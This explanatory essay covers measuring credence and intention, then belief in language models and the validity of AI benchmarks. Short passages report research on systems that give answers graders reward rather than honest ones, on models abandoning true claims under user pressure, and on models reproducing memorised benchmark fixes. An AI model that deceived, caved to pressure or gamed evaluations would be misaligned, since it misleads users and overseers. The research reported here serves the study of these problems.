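The method starts by finding something a person believes to degree ½. Suppose she prefers a holiday to a bicycle. We offer her a choice of two bets. One gives her the holiday if a coin lands heads and the bicycle if it lands tails, and the other swaps the prizes. If she doesn't mind which bet she gets, she must think heads as likely as tails. This works only if she doesn't care how the coin lands apart from the prize it brings her, a condition Ramsey called ethical neutrality.

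We can then use the coin to compare the values of other prizes. Suppose she is indifferent between getting A for heads and D for tails, and getting B for heads and C for tails:

½*A* + ½*D* = ½*B* + ½*C*

*A* − *B* = *C* − *D*

For her, A therefore exceeds B in value by exactly as much as C exceeds D. We have compared two differences without a unit, as in conjoint measurement, and enough of these comparisons give an interval scale of value.

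Finally, suppose she is indifferent between getting A for certain and a bet that pays B if it rains and C if it doesn't. If *c* is her credence in rain:

*A* = *cB* + (1 − *c*)*C*

*c* = (*A* − *C*) ÷ (*B* − *C*)

The credence is a ratio of differences, so it doesn't depend on the zero point or the unit of the value scale. The results can also show that Ramsey's assumption that she maximizes expected value is false, for example if one set of prizes gives a credence in rain of 0.3 and another gives 0.5. But the method can't test whether her credences in rain and in no rain add up to 1, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out, it presupposes that they do. Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's own theorem somewhat incomplete and offers a new one.

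In the 1950s Donald Davidson, Patrick Suppes and Sidney Siegel tried a version of the method on students. They used a die instead of a coin in case students preferred heads or tails. Three faces had one nonsense syllable, and the other three had a different one.

### Why choices do not fix a credence

Suppose a woman is indifferent between £3 if it stays dry tomorrow and £7 if it rains. If a pound is worth the same to her either way, then:

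7*c* = 3(1 − *c*)

*c* = 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30

But money might be worth more to her in the rain, when she would want a taxi. If it is worth twice as much, the £7 counts as 14:

14*c* = 3(1 − *c*)

*c* = 3 ÷ 17 ≈ 0.18

Offering her more bets of this kind doesn't help. Suppose she has to choose between £*x* if it rains and £*y* if it stays dry. If her credence in rain is 0.30 and money is worth the same to her either way, she prefers the bet on rain exactly when 3*x* is greater than 7*y*. The same is true if her credence is 3/17 and money is worth twice as much to her in the rain. Watching her spend money in the rain doesn't help either, because doubling the value of everything she could buy would not change which things she prefers. If a pound were worth only a fifth as much to her in the rain, the same choices would fit a credence of about 0.68, so we can't even tell from them whether she thinks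 rain is more likely than not.

This is consistent with the representation theorems of decision theory, the most famous of which Leonard Savage proved in 1954. If a person's preferences satisfy his axioms, then a set of probabilities, combined with a scale of value, represents her as maximizing expected value. The probabilities are unique only if we assume that a prize has the same value whatever happens, which the axioms don't guarantee. They require her to rank the prizes in the same order in both kinds of weather, and she does, since she always prefers more money to less.

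Other explanations change how credence and value combine. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* sets out six representations that imply the same preferences, including one that the philosopher Lyle Zynda proposed in 2000. In the woman's case they give these numbers:

| Representation | Credence in rain | Credence in dry weather | How she values a prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.30 | 0.70 | Credence × pounds |
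| Multiplied by ten | 3 | 7 | Credence × pounds |
| Zynda's | 3.7 | 7.3 | (Credence − 1) × pounds |
| Exponential | 2.0 | 5.0 | Credence to the power of the pounds |
| Distorted | 0.27 | 0.67 | Her attitude to risk turns the credences back into 0.30 and 0.70, which multiply the pounds |
| State-dependent | 0.18 | 0.82 | Credence × pounds, doubled in rain |

Constructivists, who think credences only describe patterns in preferences, treat all six as equivalent. Realists think credences exist in the mind and help cause preferences, so they have to say which of these differences are real. The paper defends a form of realism on which the first four rows describe the same credences in different notation, much as 10 °C and 50 °F are the same temperature, while the last two describe different states of mind. Even a realist who accepts this can't tell from the bets alone which state of mind the woman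 is in.

### Defining credence by betting

In the 1930s Bruno de Finetti avoided the problem by defining a person's credence as the price she considers fair for a bet. Suppose a ticket pays £1 if it rains. If she would either buy or sell it for 30p, her credence in rain is 0.30. Like defining loudness as whatever the halving procedure yields, this definition means the measurement cannot be wrong.

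The philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that credences can't be betting prices, because the two don't always match. Someone who thinks gambling is wrong may refuse every bet, and someone who hopes to fool an opponent may name a price she considers unfair. A defender of the definition could reply that it concerns the bets people would accept without such motives. But Eriksson and Hájek also imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent among all things. He is confident that one mountain stands across the valley and that another doesn't, but he has no betting prices, because he doesn't care whether he wins. If such a monk is possible, a person can have credences without preferences. One could say that his credences are the ones he would act on if he wanted something, but a monk who began to want things might also change his beliefs.

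A bet can also change the belief it is supposed to measure. *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* describes cases in which a person's credence that something will happen differs from her credence that it would happen if she bet on it. For example, a man may be fairly sure that he will stay calm in an interview, but a £1,000 bet on it would make him nervous. Ramsey had already compared the difficulty to measuring an electric field by putting a charge into it. Physicists can often calculate how much an instrument disturbs what it measures, but nobody can calculate how much the bet would change the man's confidence.

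Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, understood through its role in our best theory of rational belief and decision rather than through a definition. Bets can then be evidence of a degree of belief without being the same thing, just as the height of a column of mercury is evidence of temperature. The practical problem remains, because a psychologist still needs independent evidence of how much the woman values money when it rains.

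In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a note from 1929, Ramsey also moved away from his original, psychological interpretation of these probabilities. He now took them to express a condition of consistency, given the theory that people maximize expected utility. On this reading, 0.30 describes how the woman's choices fit together and need not be the strength of a feeling.

### Credences that are not single numbers

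Ramsey's method gives the woman a credence of exactly 0.30 because she is indifferent at exactly £7. But real people are often undecided over a wide range of prizes. Many philosophers therefore represent a person's credence by a set of probabilities, and call such a credence imprecise. On a common rule, the person prefers one bet to another only if every probability in the set favours the first bet.

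Suppose someone's credence in rain ranges from 0.2 to 0.4, and money is worth the same to her in any weather. She is choosing between a bet that pays £3 if it stays dry and a bet that pays a different amount if it rains. She will prefer the bet on rain only if it pays more than £12, because 0.2 × 12 equals 0.8 × 3. She will prefer the bet on dry weather only if the bet on rain pays less than £4.50, because 0.4 × 4.50 equals 0.6 × 3. Between those amounts she has no preference, and adding 10p to a £7 payout for rain would not give her one. If her credence were exactly 0.30, she would be undecided only at £7, and an extra penny would make her prefer the bet on rain.

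A range describes hesitant people better, but it replaces one exact number with two. If nothing about the woman makes her credence 0.30 instead of 0.31, it is hard to see what makes the lower end of her range 0.20 instead of 0.21.

It is also hard to say how accurate an imprecise credence is. For a single number, a common measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the credence and the truth, where the truth is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. Someone whose credence is *p* but who reports *q* should expect a penalty of:

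*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so she has no reason to report anything but her real credence. We could try to extend the score to a range by using its best value, its worst value or the average of the values at the two ends. The penalties below are the same whether or not it rains:

| Scoring method | Range from 0.2 to 0.8 | Range from 0 to 1 | Exactly 0.5 |
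|---|---|---|---|
| Best value in the range | 0.04 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Average of the two ends | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Worst value in the range | 0.64 | 1 | 0.25 |

If we score a range by its best value, someone who commits to nothing, by reporting 0 to 1, always gets a perfect score. Under the other two methods, anyone whose range is 0.2 to 0.8 would score better by reporting 0.5 instead, whatever the weather turns out to be. In 2012 Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane showed that no continuous single-number score always encourages people to report their real range. A similar conflict arises between accuracy and informativeness in people's estimates.

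Some philosophers conclude that a rational person would have exact credences, because these are easier to score for accuracy. But being easier to score doesn't make a credence exact, just as averaging three pupils' grades doesn't make the grades equally spaced. We could instead accept that some credences can't be ranked against each other by accuracy. A range from 0.2 to 0.8 would then be neither more nor less accurate than 0.5, because some of its values are closer to the truth and others are further away.

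### Davidson on beliefs and numbers

Davidson gave up experiments on choice and became one of the best-known philosophers of mind of his generation. He later recalled that in one experiment people's choices became more consistent over several sessions, although nobody told them how they were doing. Choosing itself seemed to change their preferences.

Davidson continued to compare attributing beliefs to measuring. If a parcel weighs 3 kg, the number 3 isn't inside the parcel. We use numbers because the relations among them match the relations among weights. We could also use pounds instead of kilograms. Davidson thought that we use sentences the same way to describe beliefs. If a woman believes it will rain, the sentence "it will rain" need not be written anywhere in her head. The sentence shows how her belief relates to other beliefs, because it contradicts "it will stay dry" and follows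 from "it will rain all morning". Two interpreters might describe the same person with different sentences and both be right.

*Mental Events* (1970) uses measurement to argue that there can't be strict laws of mind, meaning laws without exceptions. We can assign lengths to rods only if "longer than" is transitive. If rod A seemed longer than B, B longer than C, and C longer than A, no numbers would fit, and we would suspect our comparisons. Similarly, we can attribute beliefs to someone only if most of what they believe, want and do makes sense together.

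Suppose neuroscientists found a brain state that had always accompanied the belief that it would rain. If a strict law connected the two, they could attribute the belief from a brain scan alone. But a man might be in that state while hanging out his washing and betting on sunshine. We would then say that he didn't believe it would rain, whatever the scan showed. We attribute beliefs that make sense of what a person does, and physics has no such standard, so Davidson concluded that no strict law can connect brain states with beliefs. He also thought that psychology could have no strict laws of its own, because events outside the mind, such as a blow to the head, affect what people think.

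One can reply to Davidson with his own comparison, since transitivity constrains how we assign lengths but doesn't prevent strict laws about length. He would probably answer that transitivity belongs to the same physical theory as those laws, whereas rationality is a standard that people sometimes fail to meet. The difference is real, but measurement doesn't depend on strict laws. Weber's ratio changes for very faint stimuli, and geologists and biologists rely on generalizations with exceptions, as Jerry Fodor pointed out in 1974. If Davidson is right, a psychologist will never be able to predict the woman's bets without exception, but her confidence could still have degrees.

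### Intention

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that an intention is a commitment rather than a desire strong enough to outweigh the others. Suppose a woman likes two bookshops equally and decides to go to the one on the high street. Her decision settles the question, so she looks up which bus goes there, turns down invitations that would clash with the trip, and stops weighing the alternatives unless something changes. The strength of her desires can't explain these changes, because she may still like both shops equally.

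Researchers who study artificial agents need a definition of intention that applies to systems with no obvious feelings of commitment. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed one in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), building on earlier work by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. Roughly, an agent intends to bring about an outcome by its action if another action would have been at least as good for it had that outcome been guaranteed anyway.

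Suppose a robot gets 10 points if a plant stays healthy and loses 1 point for the effort of watering it. Watering also wets the floor, which doesn't affect the score. The robot scores 9 if it waters the plant and 0 if it doesn't. If the plant were going to be healthy anyway, doing nothing would score 10, which is better than 9, so the robot waters the plant in order to keep it healthy. If only the wet floor were guaranteed, doing nothing would still score 0, so the wet floor is a side effect. The full definition uses the smallest set of outcomes that passes this test, so that irrelevant ones don't count as intended.

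This definition captures the reason for an action but not Bratman's commitment to a plan. A robot that recalculates everything each second could satisfy it without settling anything in advance. The definition also gives a yes or a no, although the expected values it compares come in degrees. An experimenter could apply it to behaviour by guaranteeing the plant's health and seeing whether the robot stops watering. This is easier to check than the robot's exact values. But a robot that keeps watering might be acting out of habit, or might not believe the guarantee.

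Several things connected with intention come in degrees. The woman may be more or less confident that she will get to the bookshop, but this is a credence, not the strength of her intention. A man can firmly intend to give up smoking while thinking he will probably fail. Her commitment may also be more or less stable. We could rank intentions by the size of the bribe needed to make people abandon them, though this would also depend on how much they need money. Richard Holton argued in 2008 that an intention can be partial when someone pursues several plans for the same purpose and expects to drop some of them. None of these gives an intention a single size. Whether she intends to go to the high-street shop usually has a yes-or-no answer, even when her desire and confidence vary.

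### Predicting what language models do

Unlike a pupil, a language model (an AI system that generates text) can answer many questions about the same case without remembering its earlier answers. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used this to test whether one inferred credence predicts a model's answers to many different questions.

The researchers gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average. For each case the researchers collected 16 answers: one numerical probability, two answers on five-point scales and 13 yes-or-no decisions. Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. For example, in three separate prompts,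 they told the model to act if the probability was above a third, told it that a missed case was twice as bad as a false alarm, and offered it a bet that would gain 2 points or lose 1. Anyone who maximizes expected value should act in response to all three prompts when their credence exceeds a third.

The statistical formula assumes that a single hidden credence, *z*, determines how likely each decision is:

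log odds of a yes = *a* + *b* × log odds of *z*

This has the same form as an item response model with a slope, but *z* replaces ability. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from some of the answers and predicted the rest. For the most capable systems, the predictions put pairs of answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They also explained 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in the answers. Less capable systems were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden variable didn't detectably improve the predictions.

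The ordering result doesn't show that the credence has units, because stretching the scale of *z* would leave the order unchanged. The decision thresholds are better evidence. The researchers tied *z* to the stated probabilities and then estimated the credence at which each system switched from no to yes. For GPT-5.6 Terra, this credence was close to the instructed thresholds of 5, 10, 20 and 33 per cent, however the prompt described the decision. Stretching the scale unevenly would spoil this match. With weaker systems, such as Gemma 3 4B, the threshold depended on the wording and was often higher when the prompt described the decision as a bet.

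Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain the higher threshold for bets. The prompts specify what each outcome is worth, but a system might not value the outcomes as instructed, so a reluctance to bet could come from its values instead of its credence, as with the rain bet.

### What the systems report about themselves

Smolin and Wilder also found that, for the best systems, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Some earlier studies had found that systems' stated confidence didn't match their actions, and this was partly true of the weaker systems here. Their stated probabilities showed roughly how confident they were but poorly predicted where they would switch from no to yes.

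Reports of reasons seem less reliable than reports of probability. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) gave four families of language models pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, durability and how easily patients keep taking them. Each option was better than the other in at least one respect. The models had to choose one and name the attribute that mattered most. Freedman and Toni used 400 problems to estimate how much weight each model gave each attribute, then predicted its choices on 100 new ones.

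The fitted weights predicted 80.4 per cent of the choices, but the systems named the attribute with the most influence, according to the weights, only 61.0 per cent of the time. The gap is smaller than it looks, because random guessing would match half of the choices but only a quarter of the attributes. The answers were also far from random, since the systems named the thickness of the border on the drug's label in only 0.2 per cent of responses when the researchers substituted it for durability. Three of the four families named the most influential attribute more often, on all three themes, when set to reason before answering. Ministral-3-14B did so less often, though the researchers had to use a different version of the system for that family.

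The weights themselves are estimates. If safety and efficacy had almost equal influence on a choice, naming the wrong one is a small mistake. The study also measured priorities instead of credences and used less capable systems than GPT-5.6 Terra, so it doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder's result.

Training a system to report its beliefs doesn't guarantee that it will. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, represent a system's beliefs as a model of what causes what, and call the system honest if its answers report those beliefs accurately. They consider a system that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Its developers can check answers about these measurements but not about sunshine, which nobody recorded. An honest system would give its best guess about the sunshine, while another might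 give whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. Even if the developers marked every training answer accurately, the two systems could behave identically throughout training and differ only on questions the developers couldn't judge. They prove that no training based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system. Such feedback could still make honesty more likely, and the proof doesn't rule out methods that examine the inside of the system.

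### Four standards for attributing beliefs

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for saying that something inside a language model represents its beliefs. The representation should be mostly right about things the model can be expected to know (accuracy), and its contents should fit together (coherence). It should work in the same way across subjects (uniformity), and the model should actually rely on it to produce answers (use). These conditions resemble Davidson's constraints on interpreting people, but they also apply to the model's internal activity.

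Predicting behaviour is not evidence of accuracy, because a system with consistently wrong beliefs about kidney disease could be just as predictable as a good doctor. Other researchers look inside the system. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) trained a probe, a statistical classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to sort statements into true, false and neither. They treated a statement as a belief of the system when the probe classified it as true. But they trained the probe on correct labels, so it may detect information about what is true that the system has but doesn't believe in any further sense.

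Dies and colleagues measured coherence by how far the probe's probabilities would have to move to fit together under a three-valued version of probability theory. The typical adjustment was small, with medians of 0.015 to 0.062 in three subject areas, though exact coherence was uncommon. Some of this coherence may come from the probe, because the researchers labelled the conditional statements in its training data using the same kind of logic.

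The evidence for uniformity is better. When Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula to two areas and tested it on the third, it still explained roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the most capable systems' decisions, but much less for weaker systems.

However, the same system can have different credences in different conversations. Smolin and Wilder ran a further test with two systems. They had each system reason about the same case five times, and after each piece of reasoning they asked repeatedly for a probability. About half the variation in the answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. "The system's credence that this player is the werewolf" therefore doesn't fully specify a measurand, because it leaves out the conversation.

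Pressure in a conversation can also change what a system says it believes. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested eight systems from October 2025 and eight successors from February 2026 on five claims, including that 2 + 2 = 4. In some conversations, the systems abandoned or suspended these claims. Some systems agreed that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user argued that friends should trust each other. Some of the newer systems held out longer. The researchers were looking for ways to change the answers, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary conversations. A system may also say that it agrees without changing its other decisions.

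Dies and colleagues tried to measure how well a belief withstands other information. They took the other statements that the system doesn't reject and calculated the share that would leave the belief's probability above a threshold if taken as given. Across 12 systems, the median average score was 0.88 for the locations of cities and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, those with lower scores changed more under repeated challenge in 30 of the 36 combinations of system and subject. Stability therefore seems to be a matter of degree, separate from credence. But the score depends on which statements the researchers include, since adding irrelevant ones should raise it without making the belief firmer.

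That result and Smolin and Wilder's predictions are relevant to whether a system uses a credence, but Herrmann and Levinstein's condition is stricter. A probe can detect activity that accompanies an answer but doesn't affect it. To show that a system uses a credence, researchers would have to change the internal activity that seems to represent it and check whether the stated probability, bets and other decisions all shift by the amounts expected from the new credence.

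## What a benchmark score shows about understanding in AI systems

Most claims that an AI system reasons or understands are based on benchmark scores rather than on experiments with the system's internal activity. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Suppose a language model gets 90 per cent on an economics examination. To conclude that it understands economics, we have to assume that the questions and the marking are sound, that the model took the test under suitable conditions, and that the questions cover what we mean by economics. We also have to assume that right answers are as good a sign of understanding in the model as in a student. The score is not evidence for any of these assumptions, however many decimal places it is reported to.

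### Faulty questions and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI systems can repair software. Each of its 500 problems comes from a real bug report about an open-source program. The system reads the report and the code, then writes a fix, which counts as correct only if it passes tests that the system can't see. By early 2026 the best score was 80.9 per cent, up from 74.9 six months earlier.

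OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. For example, the tests for one problem require a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so many correct fixes fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

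Since OpenAI picked problems that a model often failed, flaws are probably less common in the rest of the benchmark. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If nobody could solve those and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer would score about 84 per cent, and 80.9 would be close to perfect. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning included details from the software's release notes, which pointed to a feature that the hidden tests required. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all three reproduced original fixes or details of problem descriptions, so they had presumably seen some of the material in training. Flawed tests lower a system's score and earlier exposure raises it, but nobody knows by how much for a given system, so the last digit of 80.9 is meaningless.

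Careful checking had not prevented this. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older problems and keeping 500. Reviewing thousands of questions this way is expensive, but reviewers can use the pattern of answers to decide which questions to check.

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common practice of summarizing a system by its average score. If that average contains everything the answers can tell us about the system's ability, and the answers are otherwise independent, then the Rasch model must hold. Under that model, more able systems have a better chance on every question. Getting one question right is therefore evidence of ability, which makes a system more likely to get any other question right, so every pair of questions should correlate positively. If strong systems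 tend to miss a question that weak systems get right, that question is worth checking.

One such question, from the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, asks for the total price of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and 4 ice cream bars at $0.50. The marking program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so systems that copied the question's notation were marked wrong. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks, and in the worst benchmark 84 per cent of the 50 had real flaws. Such flaws can also change rankings. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 moved from third from the bottom on GSM8K to second from the top after the benchmark was revised.

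The method may miss a flaw that hurts strong and weak systems equally, and it may flag a sound question because it depends on a different ability from the rest. Michell's complaint about discarding questions that don't fit the statistical model doesn't apply as long as an expert has to find an actual fault before a question is dropped. The statistics also require variety among the test takers. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 AI models from at least ten organizations, but many models have similar designs and training data.

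In *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) ranked six models by overall performance on a benchmark and had each model answer every question 20 times. They flagged questions on which lower-ranked models beat higher-ranked ones by more than chance would explain. On GSM8K they flagged between 4 and 28 per cent of the questions, depending on which six models they used. On GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, they flagged between 48 and 58 per cent. A flag is a reason to review a question and doesn't prove that the question is faulty. Still, if lower-ranked models beat higher-ranked ones on about half of the questions, the total score is hard to interpret as the amount of a single ability.

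### One system with two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small, unfamiliar computer games without instructions. The player must work out the rules and the goal, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for OpenAI's newest model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The two scores come from different harnesses, meaning the software, tools and rules within which an AI system takes a test. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. In the Provider Adapter harness, the software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested both at several levels of reasoning effort:

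| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best-known figures are from different rows, so part of the gap between them is not due to the harness. The harness accounts for about 36 points at maximum effort and about 80 at low effort. Anyone who saw only the last column would think the benchmark measured Astra's ability very precisely.

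Asking which score is more accurate makes no sense until someone specifies what is being measured. According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal conditions, while the other harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize thinks a future AI with fully general intelligence should be able to manage with the Standard harness.

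OpenAI prefers the second kind of test. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 13.3 per cent on the public games with the official harness. That harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record when it got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the record instead, the score rose to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but it rightly points out that its own products use these settings. It makes sense to include them when testing what a customer's system can do.

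It is a mistake to compare scores from different harnesses. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7 per cent. This is still an enormous improvement, but it leaves room for more, whereas OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents 99.9 per cent as the top of the benchmark.

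A percentage also needs a human comparison. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games. ARC Prize says that people can solve all the games, but the score penalizes extra actions, so a person can solve every game and still score below 100 per cent.

### What the questions cover

Calculator-free mathematics contests use numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A system could do well on such problems and still fail when the same problems contain larger numbers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives this example in a review of how researchers design benchmarks for language models and whether the results support the claims based on them.

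The review started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published between 2018 and 2024. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. A language model then screened these for relevance, which left 522, and 29 expert reviewers narrowed them to 445. The reviewers answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what it claimed to measure, which tasks it used, how it scored the answers and what it concluded.

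| What the reviewers found | Share |
|---|---|
| The paper defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested, among papers that give one | 47.8% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| The paper uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| The paper gives evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |

At least 27 per cent of the benchmarks also included questions chosen because they were easy to obtain. An economics benchmark made this way may cover only the topics for which old examinations are available online.

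The low figure for statistics is surprising because the calculation is easy. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions right, and the questions are a random sample, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. The model's success rate on all questions of that kind could plausibly be from 84 to 96 per cent. With the same score on 1,000 questions, the range narrows to 88 to 92 per cent. But both ranges assume random sampling, which only 17.1 per cent of the benchmarks used even in part, and neither accounts for the problems that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified.

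Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Researchers should define what they want to measure, avoid measuring anything else, choose representative tasks, and acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse. They should also check whether models have already seen the questions, compare models statistically, study the errors, and explain why the benchmark is valid. Bean and colleagues apply these recommendations to GSM8K and conclude that it is a generally valid test of school mathematics problems. They are less sure about its makers' claim that it tests reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and a model might fail one because it misread a sentence.

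The review has weaknesses too. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the percentages in the table are more exact than the judgements behind them. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some of the most influential ones. But its main finding, that nearly every paper had at least one weakness, doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

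### Tests made for people

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2025) argues that intelligence tests, personality questionnaires and examinations may not measure in language models what they measure in people. It compares giving a model these tests to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot's arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

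An older worry was cheating by programmers. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers can study the tasks in a human intelligence test, work out a general solution, and write it into a program. ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, worked in much the same way. The answers such a program gives are correct, but the intelligence belongs to the programmer. Nobody programs a language model this way, but its training data may include the test questions.

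Even without cheating, a human test works for AI systems only if it has measurement invariance, the condition that a test relates to the attribute in the same way in every group tested. In a simple model, the answer to one item depends on the attribute like this:

answer = *a* + *bT* + error

Here *T* is the person's level of the attribute, *b* is how strongly the answer depends on it, and *a* is a constant. Full invariance requires a person and an AI system with the same *T* to have the same chance of giving each answer. If *a* differs between the groups, equal scores stand for unequal levels of the attribute. If *b* differs, equal differences in score stand for unequal differences in the attribute. If *b* is zero for AI systems, their scores contain no information about the attribute.

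Suppose a personality questionnaire asks people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agree that they are outgoing and that they are quiet. The second answer counts in reverse, so a 4 becomes a 2. A language model that answers 4 to everything therefore averages 3 for extraversion. In one large human sample, the averages for the five main personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would seem to have a normal human personality. Sühr and colleagues cite an earlier study that found some language models answer this way. People who call themselves outgoing seldom also call themselves quiet, so researchers can detect such uniform answers by checking how answers to different questions are related instead of comparing averages.

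Invariance can also fail between two language models. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge with about 14,000 questions, has 1,763 on law and only 303 on chemistry. If extra training raised one model's success rate in law by 20 points, its overall score would rise by about 2.5 points. The same improvement in chemistry would raise another model's overall score by only about 0.4 points, but this would not show that the first model had gained six times as much general intelligence as the second.

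The title's advice to stop goes further than the argument supports. The argument shows that researchers should test for invariance before treating a high score as evidence of a human trait, but they can only do so by giving the human test to AI systems. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that it is also unclear how to test for invariance. The test requires a sample from some population, and nobody knows what the population of language models is. One public leaderboard lists about 4,500, but many are variants of a few originals.

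### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o once explained correctly that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether the words rhymed, it said they didn't. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to show how a test can work for people and fail for AI systems.

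Mancoridis and colleagues describe a person's understanding of a concept as a rule that sorts examples into right and wrong. Countless rules are possible, but people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition wrong and write faulty haikus in a predictable way. Examiners can therefore ask a few questions and expect that nobody with a common misunderstanding will answer all of them correctly. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. If AI systems misunderstand concepts in other ways, they can answer the keystone questions correctly without having the right rule. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

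To see how common it is, the researchers asked seven language models about 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. They were then asked to use the concepts they had defined correctly by recognizing examples, producing new ones, and editing examples to fit or not fit the concept. They failed 40 per cent of the time at both producing and editing. The reported failure rate for recognizing examples is 0.55, on a scale where 1 means guessing. Since guessing is wrong half the time, the models were wrong in about 27 per cent of cases.

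A teacher might object that students also recite definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition isn't enough to show understanding even in people, and the experiment shows a weakness that people share. Some of the tasks also require other skills, so a system may know what a haiku is and still miscount syllables. GPT-4o's mistake is harder to explain this way, because the model correctly identified afterwards that the words didn't rhyme. The combination of its answers seems unlike a person's.

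These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the failure rates may not apply to current ones. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, are evidence that it could both state and use one kind of concept, the rules of a game. Nobody gave Astra the rules. It worked them out, recorded them in its own shorthand, and used them to plan. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels. These results don't show that Astra can apply everything it can define, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not claim that success at them amounts to general intelligence.

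### Networks and predictions

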